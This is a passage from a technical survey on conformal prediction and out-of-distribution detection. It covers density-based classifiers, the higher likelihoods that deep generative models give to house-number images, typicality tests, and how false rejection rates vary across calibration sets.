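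The guarantee gives no matching bound on how often OOD inputs receive the empty set. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) points out that existing conformal classifiers assume a finite list of labels known in advance. If an input belongs to a class outside that list, no set of known labels can contain the right one, so the empty set is the best possible answer.

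The false rejection rate can also be well below α for valid inputs, because not every miss is an empty set:

P(Y is not in C(X)) = P(C(X) is empty) + P(C(X) holds only wrong labels).

How the misses divide depends on the positions of the classes. An input that fails its own class's threshold lies on the outskirts of that class. If the region of another class covers that spot, the input gets a wrong label, and otherwise it gets none. For two equally common normal classes with exact densities and α = 0.05, the shares of valid inputs are:

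| Centres of A and B | True label missing | Empty set | Only the wrong label | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and 3 | 5% | 5.0% | below 0.01% | 0% |
| −2 and 2 | 5% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 0% |
| −1 and 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 46% |

Moving the classes apart turns wrong labels into empty sets. Half of the misses lie on the side facing away from the other class, so those are empty in all three rows. In a space with many classes, an input may have neighbouring classes on every side, and more of its misses can then end up as wrong labels. (Two classes that coincide exactly are an odd exception. Their labels pass or fail together, so every miss is an empty set again.)

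A classifier with well-separated classes is therefore more trustworthy when it answers, but it also rejects more valid inputs at the same α. Card and colleagues describe the extreme case, which they say would be unusual in practice. If α is 0.2 and 20% of the test inputs get empty sets, nearly all the other answers should be right, because the empty sets already account for all the expected errors.

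*Conformal Prediction Based on K-Nearest Neighbors for Discrimination of Ginsengs* classifies ginseng samples by their smell, measured with an electronic nose (a set of gas sensors). A nearest-neighbour conformal classifier labelled the samples one at a time with α = 0.2, and each sample joined the training set after its prediction. Sets with several labels stopped appearing once the training set held more than 133 samples, and empty sets began to appear beyond 159. The paper explains that the samples given empty sets were very likely outliers, but all the samples came from the known classes, and there is a simpler explanation. With α = 0.2, the procedure omits the true label about 20% of the time. If the classifier's single labels are almost always right, it can reach that rate only by returning empty sets for valid samples.

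A user who doesn't want to fix α in advance can look at the largest p-value that any label gets. Card and colleagues call this *credibility*, the established term. It is the lowest α at which the classifier returns the empty set.

 

A second number, *confidence*, is one minus the second-largest p-value. Suppose three labels have p-values of 0.03, 0.004 and 0.001. The confidence in the first label is 99.6% because the other two fit so badly, but the credibility is only 3% because the first label fits badly too. At α = 0.05 the classifier returns the empty set.

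### A thousand classes of photographs

Hechtlinger and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They removed the last layer of Xception, an image network from 2016, so that it turned each photograph into 2,048 numbers. They then fitted a separate kernel density estimate to the training images of each class.

With roughly 1,200 images per class in 2,048 dimensions, the estimated density values cannot be accurate. Hechtlinger and colleagues reply that the method only needs the estimates to rank inputs correctly. As a check, they picked the label with the highest estimated density for each validation image. This label was correct for 72.1% of the images, compared with 79% for Xception itself, and the true label was among the top five for 86.3%, compared with 94.5%. The check supports their reply only indirectly, because it compares different classes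 on one image, while a threshold depends on how one class's estimate ranks different images. Xception had also learned from the same labels, so its features already separated the classes.

At α = 0.5, half of the valid images got a set containing the true label and 25.2% got the empty set, which is about half the false rejection rate that the bound allows. The remaining 24.8% must have received only wrong labels. Images received 2.7 labels on average.

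The paper prints the classifier's label sets at α = 0.7 for the first 20 validation images. Nine sets included the true label, two contained only a wrong label, and nine were empty. The rejected images included a garter snake, a bakery and a grey whale, all of which are ImageNet classes.

For OOD inputs, the tests used random noise, abstract paintings by Jackson Pollock, and a famous photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston, since ImageNet has no class for boxing. Sets can only lose labels as α rises, so the result at α = 0.5 also gives a lower limit for the false rejection rate at 0.55:

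| OOD input | Level α | Empty sets | Valid images that get the empty set at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.01 | 100 of 100 | at most about 1% |
| Pollock paintings | 0.5 | 11 of 11 | 25.2% |
| Boxing photograph | 0.55 | 1 of 1 | between 25.2% and about 55% |

Noise looks nothing like a photograph, and the detector caught all of it while rejecting almost no valid images. The boxing photograph shows people, ropes and a crowd, much like images in ImageNet's sports classes. Catching it required an α at which the detector also rejects at least a quarter of the valid images. The paper reports the paintings only at α = 0.5, so a lower α might have been enough for them. These results come from 112 images, most of them noise, and from networks that are now old. A better network would change the numbers, but catching OOD inputs close to the training classes would still mean rejecting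 more valid images than catching other OOD inputs.

For comparison, Hechtlinger and colleagues gave the same images to Inception-v4, an ordinary classifier. It assigned seven of the eleven paintings to classes such as "Coil", "Ant" and "Spider Web" with a probability above 0.5. It labelled the boxing photograph "Volleyball" with a probability of 0.38, and its top five labels were all sports. On noise, its top label was "Kite", with an average probability of 0.08. These results show that an ordinary classifier gives a label even to such images, but not that densities detect OOD inputs better, because a user could also reject images whose top probability is low. A rule that required at least 0.5 would have rejected the boxing photograph and the other four paintings. The paper does not compare the two detectors at the same false rejection rate, which a fair comparison would require.

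Messoudi, Rousseau and Destercke (2020) are more optimistic in *Deep Conformal Prediction for Robust Models*, calling conformal prediction a convincing solution to the problem that deep networks can be highly confident in unreliable predictions. The ImageNet results support this for noise, but much less for the boxing photograph.

Hechtlinger and colleagues also tested adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to fool a classifier. At α = 0.25, the share of label sets that contained the true label ranged from 77% under the mildest attack to 8% under an attack that changed the images more and produced mostly empty sets.

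### Faces from another collection

In a second experiment, Hechtlinger and colleagues trained a small network on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, to classify faces as male or female. The network correctly classified 96.3% of held-out CelebA images. They then used its features for the density method.

On CelebA, at every level of α tested, a fraction of about 1 − α of the label sets contained the true label and about α were empty. Almost every miss was therefore an empty set, as in the example with centres at −3 and 3, and a user would hardly ever see a set containing only wrong labels. However, this also means that false rejections reach their upper limit. At α = 0.2, the detector rejects about a fifth of the valid faces, whereas on ImageNet many of the misses would have been wrong labels instead.

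On IMDB-Wiki, a collection of more than 500,000 photographs from the film database IMDB and from Wikipedia, the same network was right only 57.7% of the time, little better than a coin toss. CelebA's preparation aligns all faces to a fixed position, while poses in IMDB-Wiki vary more, and the experiment did not change how either collection was prepared.

On IMDB-Wiki, the density method's label sets contained the true label much more than 57.7% of the time at low α, but many of them held both labels. At high α, the method gave few wrong answers and many empty sets. Hechtlinger and colleagues conclude that the method still gives sensible results where the standard classifier fails, and that a user can choose which kind of error to accept.

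A set with both labels always contains the right one, so a classifier that returned both for every photograph would score 100%. Accuracy measured this way is not comparable with the 57.7% of a classifier that must choose one label. The empty sets are more informative, since they indicate that the images differ from those the network was trained on. They are correct detections if the user wants to keep unfamiliar images away from the network, but false rejections if the user regards any ordinary portrait as a valid input. The bound does not limit these false rejections, because the calibration images came from a different collection.

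### A score that takes other classes into account

Hechtlinger and colleagues argue that this caution suits applications where many outliers are likely, or where the training data do not represent every kind of input the system will receive. They also note that evaluating a large number of kernel density estimates for every image is slow, and that the boundaries between classes are less precise than a standard classifier's because each class's region is estimated without regard to the other classes.

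Changing the score while keeping the separate thresholds can make the sets smaller. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) does this with energy-based scores on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. At α = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the average set became smaller, and in most cases coverage within each class stayed as good or improved slightly. These measurements were made on valid images, so they don't show what happens to OOD images.

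The remedy of Hechtlinger and colleagues stays with densities. They subtract from each class's density a multiple λ of the densities of all other classes:

score of x for class y = p(x|y) − λ × (sum of p(x|y′) over all other classes y′).

An input now scores well for a class only if it is typical of that class and not of the others. On the Iris data, this moved the boundaries between species close to those of standard classifiers, while points far from any flower in the data still received an empty label set.

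The choice of λ affects how much the prediction regions overlap. For the two normal classes centred at −1 and 1, with α = 0.05, the region for B runs from −0.96 to 2.96 without a penalty and from −0.81 to 3.17 with λ = 0.1. The penalty reduces the overlap with A's region and lowers the average set size from 1.43 labels to 1.38, but inputs far from both classes still get the empty set.

With λ = 1, the detector fails to reject inputs far from both classes. About 16% of the inputs from B lie below 0, where A has the higher density, so their penalised scores are negative. The threshold must be low enough to accept 95% of B's inputs, so it is negative too. Far from both classes, both densities are almost zero, so the penalised scores are also almost zero and exceed the threshold. The classifier therefore returns both labels for an input at 10, or at 1,000, although the false rejection bound still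 holds.

The classifier can return an empty set for distant inputs only if the threshold of every class stays above zero. In this example, λ must be below about 0.275, while with class centres at −3 and 3 it could be in the thousands. An engineer can check the condition using only held-out valid examples, by calculating the share of each class with a penalised score of zero or less. If that share reaches α for any class, the classifier will assign that class's label to inputs arbitrarily far from the training data.

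## Likelihoods from deep generative models

Kernel density estimates need too many examples to work on raw images, so Hechtlinger and colleagues applied them to the features of a trained classifier. Deep generative models are neural networks that learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. Many of them can also estimate the density of any input, including raw images. They need no labels, which made them appealing for OOD detection, but in 2018 researchers found that they can assign higher densities to OOD images than to valid ones.

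### From a generative model to a conformity score

Papers call the logarithm of this density the *log-likelihood* of the input. A *normalizing flow* computes it with an invertible network f, which turns an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x) of the same length. The designer chooses a simple distribution for z, usually independent standard normal variables. The rule for changing coordinates then gives

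log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the log-density of z under the simple distribution. The second, the *volume term*, accounts for how much f stretches or compresses space around x. Training adjusts f to maximize the average log-likelihood of the training images. To generate an image, the model draws z from the simple distribution and applies the inverse of f.

Glow, a flow from 2018, stacks many simple layers whose volume terms are easy to compute. A continuous flow instead moves the input gradually along a velocity field and adds up the changes in volume as it goes. *Flow matching* is a method for training continuous flows. It takes a noise vector Z, a training image X and a random time t between 0 and 1, and trains a network to predict the direction X − Z from the mixture (1 − t)Z + tX.

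Other models take different routes to a likelihood:

- An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the previous ones and multiplies the predicted probabilities.
- A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from a hidden code. The exact likelihood would require an integral over all possible codes, so the model provides a lower bound instead.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from its inputs. It also provides a lower bound, but *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* explains how to turn the same network into a continuous flow, which gives the log-likelihood up to numerical error.

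Even an exact log-likelihood describes only the model's distribution, which may differ from the distribution of valid inputs. A detector can still use the log-likelihood or a lower bound on it directly as a conformity score, as long as it computes the score in the same way for every image.

Conformal prediction can also be used with generative models to produce a set of outputs that contains an acceptable one with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee concerns the model's outputs and assumes that the input is valid. An OOD detector instead tests the input itself, and the model need not generate anything.

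### Higher likelihoods for house numbers

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed likelihoods for held-out CIFAR-10 images and for images from SVHN, a collection of street photographs of house numbers. They repeated the experiment with two greyscale collections, FashionMNIST (clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

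They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure therefore means a higher likelihood:

| Training data | Held-out valid images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. This corresponds to a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high for SVHN. The whole distribution of SVHN log-likelihoods was shifted upwards, so the gap was not caused by a few extreme images.

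PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same effect. So did Glow models trained on CelebA and ImageNet, which gave SVHN higher likelihoods than their own training data. A model trained on SVHN, however, did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than SVHN. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping training earlier would not have helped. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

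To find the cause, Nalisnick and colleagues looked at the two terms of the flow's likelihood formula. The first term was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be for OOD images, but the volume term was higher by a larger amount. They then trained a flow whose volume term is the same for every input, and SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

For this second flow, they approximated the difference in average log-likelihood from the means and variances of the pixels. In one dimension, for example, if a normal model has standard deviation σ, and the data have the same mean as the model and variance v, their average log-density is a constant minus v/(2σ²), so data that vary less score higher.

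SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's pixel values vary less. Their variances, summed over all positions, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in the three colour channels, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The approximation, which the paper calls crude, predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever parameters this kind of flow has learned. In a further check, moving either dataset's pixel values towards mid-grey raised its likelihood.

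### What the conformal guarantee does with such a score

Suppose an engineer uses these log-likelihoods to calibrate a detector on held-out CIFAR-10 images with α = 0.05. The detector rejects images with unusually low likelihoods, including about 5% of valid images. Most images of house numbers have high likelihoods, so the detector accepts them.

A newer model has the same problem. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a flow-matching model on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.105 against SVHN. This means a valid CIFAR-10 image had a higher likelihood than an SVHN house number in only about one in ten pairs.

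With this AUROC, a detector that falsely rejects 5% of valid images (α = 0.05) can detect at most 11% of OOD images. Call its detection rate D. The detection rate cannot fall as the false rejection rate rises, so it is at least D over the remaining 95% of the curve. The area under the curve, 0.105, is therefore at least 0.95 × D, so D is at most 0.105/0.95, or 11%. The actual rate is probably much lower. If the log-likelihoods of both collections were normally distributed with equal spread, the detector would reject about 0.03% of house numbers and would reject valid images more than 150 times as often.

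Reversing the score, so that the detector rejects high likelihoods, would catch many house numbers but fail on other inputs. Bomatter and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 model on altered versions of CIFAR-10 images. The log-likelihood separated images with added Gaussian noise from the originals almost perfectly, with an AUROC that rounds to 1.00, but its AUROC was only 0.20 for blurred images and 0.19 for images with altered contrast. The reversed score would catch many of the blurred images but accept nearly all the noisy ones.

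### The densest point of a Gaussian is not typical

One explanation for the paradox comes from the geometry of high-dimensional distributions. For 3,072 independent standard normal variables, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values, the log-density at a point is a constant minus s/2, where s is the squared distance from the centre. Each coordinate contributes a squared normal variable with mean 1 and variance 2, so s has mean 3,072 and variance 6,144. Its standard deviation is about 78.

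Nearly all points drawn from this distribution lie at a distance close to √3,072, or about 55.4, from the centre. The centre has s = 0, so its log-density is 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher than that of a typical point. But the probability of drawing a point within half the typical distance of the centre is below 10⁻⁴²⁴. This is because the volume at distance r grows in proportion to r³⁰⁷¹, which outweighs the falling density until r reaches about 55.

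The thin shell around that distance is the *typical set*. More generally, an input belongs to the typical set if its log-likelihood is within a small margin ε of the distribution's average log-likelihood. For the Gaussian, this means that |s − 3,072|/2 is at most ε.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed that house numbers also have high density under a CIFAR-10 model but lie outside the region from which the model draws its samples. This would explain why the model never generates anything that looks like a house number.

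### The typicality test

The *typicality test* measures how far an input's log-likelihood is from the average in either direction:

T(x) = |log p(x) − average log-likelihood of the training data|.

A large T counts as unusual, so −T(x) can serve as a conformity score. The average comes from the training data, so the false rejection bound still holds.

The Gaussian example shows the difference from an ordinary density test. At α = 0.05, the density test accepts every point with s below about 3,202, including the centre. The typicality test accepts points with s between about 2,918 and 3,226. With exact densities, the two tests reject these shares of inputs:

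| Inputs | Density test | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: standard deviation 1 | 5% | 5% |
| OOD: standard deviation 0.95 | almost 0% | 98% |
| OOD: standard deviation 1.05 | 98% | 97% |

The second row is a simple version of the SVHN problem, with OOD inputs that have the same mean as the valid ones but vary less. The typicality test detects them but needs a slightly higher outer limit. In 3,072 dimensions, this small increase makes the volume of the accepted region nearly 80,000 times as large. The density test is therefore still far better for OOD inputs spread evenly over the space, which is consistent with the minimum-volume property.

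Nalisnick and colleagues applied their test mainly to batches. They averaged the log-likelihoods of all the images in a batch and compared the result with the training average. They set the threshold by resampling batches of held-out valid images, with a target of 1% false rejections. Glow models gave these detection rates:

| Training data | OOD images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
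|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

False rejections of valid batches stayed between 0% and 2%. Larger batches help because averaging M log-likelihoods divides their random variation by √M, while the average difference between the two collections stays the same. However, every image in a batch must come from the same source, but a detector that protects a classifier usually has to decide about each image separately.

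For single images, Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.790 for the typicality test on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.105 for the log-likelihood. Even with the typicality test, a randomly chosen valid CIFAR-10 image scores as less typical than a randomly chosen SVHN house number about a fifth of the time.

The typicality test cannot distinguish two datasets whose log-likelihoods have the same distribution. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST, a dataset of letter images, almost the same distribution of log-likelihoods as FashionMNIST, and the test rejected only 1% of NotMNIST batches even with 25 images per batch. The log-likelihoods of CelebA and CIFAR-10 also overlapped almost completely under a Glow trained on CelebA.

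### The cost to plain valid images

The typicality test rejects valid inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. At the same α, the limit on the share of valid inputs rejected is unchanged, but some of the rejected inputs are now the images with the highest likelihoods.

For photographs, these are mostly simple pictures with a plain background. When Bomatter and colleagues ranked a mixture of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by typicality, the images that scored as least typical were valid CIFAR-10 images of this kind. CIFAR-10 images vary so much that they had both the highest and the lowest likelihoods in the mixture. A photograph of an aeroplane against an empty sky could therefore score as less typical than a house number from SVHN.

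Morningstar and colleagues' density-of-states estimation extends the typicality test to several statistics. For flows, these are the log-likelihood and its two terms, the log-density of z and the volume term. The method fits a one-dimensional kernel density estimate to each statistic's values on the training images. An input scores low if its values are rare among valid images, whether those values are high or low. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the method raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.802, and also flagged some of the valid images with the highest likelihoods.

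Another proposal, the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), uses several models trained from different starting points. It subtracts the variance of the models' log-likelihoods from their mean, on the assumption that the models disagree more about OOD images. Choi and colleagues reported that this solved the SVHN problem, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result with five Glow models. Bomatter and colleagues found that the variances for valid and OOD images largely overlapped, and measured an AUROC of 0.332.

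### Is the model wrong, or the test?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the failures to errors in the model. They argue that the CIFAR-10 distribution would not produce a house number even in an infinite sample, so the true density of valid inputs at a house number is zero, and a model that gives it a high density is wrong. With the true density, the ordinary test would separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers perfectly.

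Even a small error in these models can give house numbers higher likelihoods than valid images, so the models can still generate convincing images and almost never house numbers. Zhang and colleagues give an example with 1,000,000 equally likely valid images and 10,000 OOD images. A nearly perfect model moves 1% of the probability from the valid images to the OOD images and divides it equally among them. Each OOD image then has probability 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, while each valid image has 0.99 in a million. The model ranks every OOD image above every valid one, although 99% of the images it generates are valid.

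This error would barely affect ordinary tests of model quality, because it raises the average negative log-likelihood of valid images only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats. With only 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability to them is enough, and the average rises to 13.8156. The example requires far fewer possible OOD images than valid ones, which is plausible for SVHN because there are many more ways to fill an image with varied texture than with smooth areas.

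Zhang and colleagues also object to the typical set itself. In a long sequence of independent bits, each of which is 1 with probability 75%, the typical sequences have about 75% ones. The all-ones sequence is the most probable single sequence, but it is not typical. Replacing one typical sequence in the set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly higher probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore don't justify excluding the all-ones sequence. A user would need some other reason, such as a belief that OOD inputs tend to be unusually simple.

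Their last objection is that the typical-set explanation requires valid and OOD inputs to overlap. If they do, no detector can separate them perfectly, and a less accurate model may even detect OOD inputs better. To show this, they treated a trained Glow model as the true source of valid images and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. Against CelebA faces, the first model's exact density gave an AUROC of 0.96 and the second model's approximation gave 0.98.

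An equation in Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, helps to locate the disagreement. Let P be the distribution of valid inputs and Q that of OOD inputs. For a perfect model, the average log-likelihood of valid inputs minus that of OOD inputs is

KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P).

H is the entropy, which is higher for more varied data, and KL(Q‖P) measures how badly P describes inputs from Q. If Q is much less varied than P but P still describes it fairly well, the result is negative and even a perfect model ranks the inputs in the wrong order. This happens in the Gaussian example with standard deviation 0.95. But if P gives zero density to inputs from Q, KL(Q‖P) is infinite and a perfect model ranks the inputs correctly.

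The dispute is therefore about whether images of house numbers have any density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution. Zhang and colleagues assume they have none. They acknowledge that nobody can test this, but it is the more plausible assumption for these two datasets. It also weakens Le Lan and Dinh's objection about coordinates, because a density of zero stays zero under any invertible change of coordinates.

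The two explanations are easier to reconcile for the trained model, because Nalisnick and colleagues describe the model's typical set, not the true distribution's. A model can place high density on house numbers without ever generating them, whatever the reason for that density. Zhang and colleagues accept that the typicality test helps, but regard it as a correction for the model's errors. Their view implies that a better model could catch house numbers without rejecting plain valid images. They support this with a PixelCNN++ model that was trained to give OOD images low likelihoods and did so without lowering the likelihood of valid images. However, that training requires examples of OOD images.

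A perfect density or typicality score would still miss some OOD inputs. Zhang and colleagues start from a two-dimensional normal distribution and move every point onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre. The new points form an obviously different distribution, but their densities under the original one are distributed exactly as before. No test that uses only this density can distinguish the two better than chance.

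(They also state that typicality is useless whenever the log-likelihood does no better than chance, which is too strong. Suppose the two groups have normally distributed log-likelihoods with the same average, but the OOD values have twice the standard deviation. The log-likelihood then has an AUROC of 0.5, while typicality reaches about 0.70.)

### Tabular data and learned features

The paradox is common between image collections but seems rare in tabular data. Kim and colleagues trained flows on 47 tabular datasets from ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection problems, using half of the normal examples. They tested on the other half and all the anomalies. The log-likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods they compared. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where it was 0.465. The log-likelihood also performed better overall than the typicality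 test.

The comparison used the settings that gave each method its best average AUROC across the same datasets. A user without examples of anomalies could not choose settings this way. This is a bigger problem for the scores than for the ranking, because it applied to all the methods.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between tables and images partly to dimension. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. To test this, they reduced images to a smaller number of independent components and trained flows on those. They used CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories, as valid data and SVHN as OOD data. The AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. Even with 30 components, the log-likelihood still ranked most pairs in the wrong order, so high dimension cannot be the whole explanation.

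The second factor they propose is correlation. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, whereas the columns of a table often measure unrelated things. They measure correlation indirectly, by comparing the number of dimensions along which the data actually vary with the number of recorded values. By one estimate, CIFAR-10 images vary along only about 11 dimensions, or 0.4% of the number of recorded values. For four tables they list as examples, the share is between 39% and 81%.

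If pixels are the problem, a model of learned features should do better. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* tests this with a diffusion model trained on the features of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. With CIFAR-10 as valid data, its log-likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.933 against SVHN, compared with 0.105 for the flow-matching model of pixels. The use of features may not explain the whole difference, because the models also differ in other ways and the classifier had learned from labels.

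The results were much worse on ImageNet-200, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes:

| Score on ResNet-18 features | AUROC, similar OOD images | AUROC, more distant OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion log-likelihood | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Simple Gaussian | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.816 | 0.932 |

A more flexible density model is not always a better OOD detector, even in a suitable representation. A simple Gaussian detected OOD images better than the diffusion model, which the paper suggests may have been too small or poorly tuned for 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model clearly outperformed both the Gaussian and a kernel density estimate.

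### Testing the noise instead of the likelihood

The typicality test in the Gaussian example can also miss anomalous inputs. A list of 3,072 ones passes because its squared distance from the centre is exactly 3,072, but no one would expect 3,072 independent random draws to be equal. A test that examines the individual numbers could detect this list.

Bomatter and colleagues use this idea in a method called Signal in the Noise. They run the continuous flow backwards to turn an image into its noise vector z. If the model is good, a valid image should give a vector that looks like 3,072 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The method checks two properties:

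1. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the distribution of the 3,072 numbers with the bell curve.
2. The variation in their power spectrum, which shows how strongly each frequency is present, reveals regular patterns. The standard deviation of the spectrum divided by its mean should be about 1 for pure noise, and it is higher if the numbers are correlated.

The method converts each statistic into its rank among valid images and takes the more suspicious of the two ranks as the score. Rejecting every image whose score is in the most suspicious 5% of ranks could reject nearly 10% of valid images, because either statistic can trigger a rejection. The paper therefore calibrates the combined score separately.

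The AUROC values for single images were:

| Valid images | OOD images | Log-likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
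| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

Typicality is worse than the plain log-likelihood in four of the six rows. It helps only in the two rows where the OOD images have clearly higher likelihoods than the valid ones. The new method does best in five rows, but with an AUROC of 0.671 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, it would still miss many faces.

These comparisons depend on how researchers prepare the images. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the CelebA photographs to the size of CIFAR-10 images, because enlarging the CIFAR-10 images would blur them and make the two datasets easy to tell apart. They cite an earlier detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its designers also shrank the CelebA photographs.

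On 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images, Signal in the Noise had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for density of states, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the log-likelihood. Its lowest AUROC was 0.60, for altered contrast. Like typicality, it also scores some plain CIFAR-10 photographs as highly anomalous, though for a different reason. The flow fails to turn large areas of constant background into proper noise, even in valid images.

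### Recordings of brain activity

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) tests medical signals instead of the usual image collections. The signals are electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. The study used two clinical datasets with more than 1,000 participants each and divided the recordings into two-second pieces. With 19 channels, each measured 100 times per second, a piece has 3,800 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image.

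One study created OOD inputs by altering valid recordings in ways that could happen in a hospital. For example, it changed the sampling rate, swapped channels as if someone had plugged electrodes into the wrong sockets, or filtered out some frequencies. It then compared scores from a classifier with scores from a flow-matching model, including the flow-matching model's log-likelihood, typicality, density of states and Signal in the Noise.

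The classifier's scores mostly failed to detect the altered recordings. The generative scores did considerably better, and improved as the changes became more severe. But both kinds of score helped predict when the classifier would make a wrong diagnosis. Bomatter and Gouk explain that a classifier's score can indicate that a valid recording is hard to diagnose, while a generative score indicates that the recording is unfamiliar. They recommend combining the two, since a classifier can fail for either reason.

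## How many valid inputs the guarantee allows to be rejected

The conformal guarantee limits the average false rejection rate to α. It is easy to read it as a promise about one particular detector, or about the alerts that the detector raises, but these involve other quantities, and some of them are much larger. For a detector with α = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration examples, typical values are:

| Quantity | Value |
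|---|---|
| Average false rejection rate over all possible calibration sets | at most 5% |
| False rejection rate with one calibration set | 3.9% to 6.2% for nine sets in ten |
| Chance of at least one false rejection in a batch of 100 valid inputs | 99% |
| Share of rejected inputs that are valid | 86% |

The last figure assumes that 1% of all inputs are OOD and that the detector catches 80% of them.

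### The rate for one calibration set

An engineer normally collects one calibration set and uses it for every later input. As before, the cutoff is the l-th lowest calibration score, where l is α(n + 1) rounded down. If the calibration examples happen to score unusually high, this cutoff is too high, and the detector rejects more than a share α of valid inputs for as long as it uses that set.

Bates and colleagues use a known result for the distribution of this rate over random calibration sets:

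false rejection rate ~ Beta(l, n + 1 − l).

This follows from replacing each score with the share of valid inputs that score at or below it. For valid inputs, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The false rejection rate is the cutoff's share, so it has the same distribution as the l-th lowest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which is this beta distribution. Its mean is a = l/(n + 1), which is at most α, and its standard deviation is √(a(1 − a)/(n + 2)).

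The law requires continuous scores, so that ties do not occur, and a scoring function that was fixed before calibration. It also requires valid inputs to be independent draws from one distribution, not merely exchangeable. At α = 0.05, it gives these spreads:

| Calibration examples | l | Standard deviation | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.1 points | 2.0% to 8.9% |
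| 1,000 | 50 | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

With 100 calibration examples, 44% of calibration sets lead to rejecting more than 5% of valid inputs, and 2.4% lead to rejecting more than 10%. A classifier that calibrates each of 1,000 classes separately, with 100 held-out examples per class, would therefore omit the true label more than 10% of the time for about 24 of the classes.

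The standard deviation of the false rejection rate is roughly α/√(nα), so a lower α needs more calibration examples for the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues point out that a detector with α = 0.01 and 1,600 calibration examples can still reject more than 1.5% of valid inputs. Under the beta law, the chance of this is about 3%.

Novello and colleagues checked the law on SVHN's house numbers, this time as valid data. They divided an extra collection of more than 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they measured the false rejection rate at α = 0.1 on the remaining 520,000-plus images. The law predicts a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so about nine sets in ten should give a rate between 9.5% and 10.5%. A beta distribution fitted to the 53 measured rates had parameters very close to the predicted ones. This was a favourable test, because the calibration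 and test images came from the same collection. The law does not predict what happens when valid inputs change after calibration.

### Making the limit hold for most calibration sets

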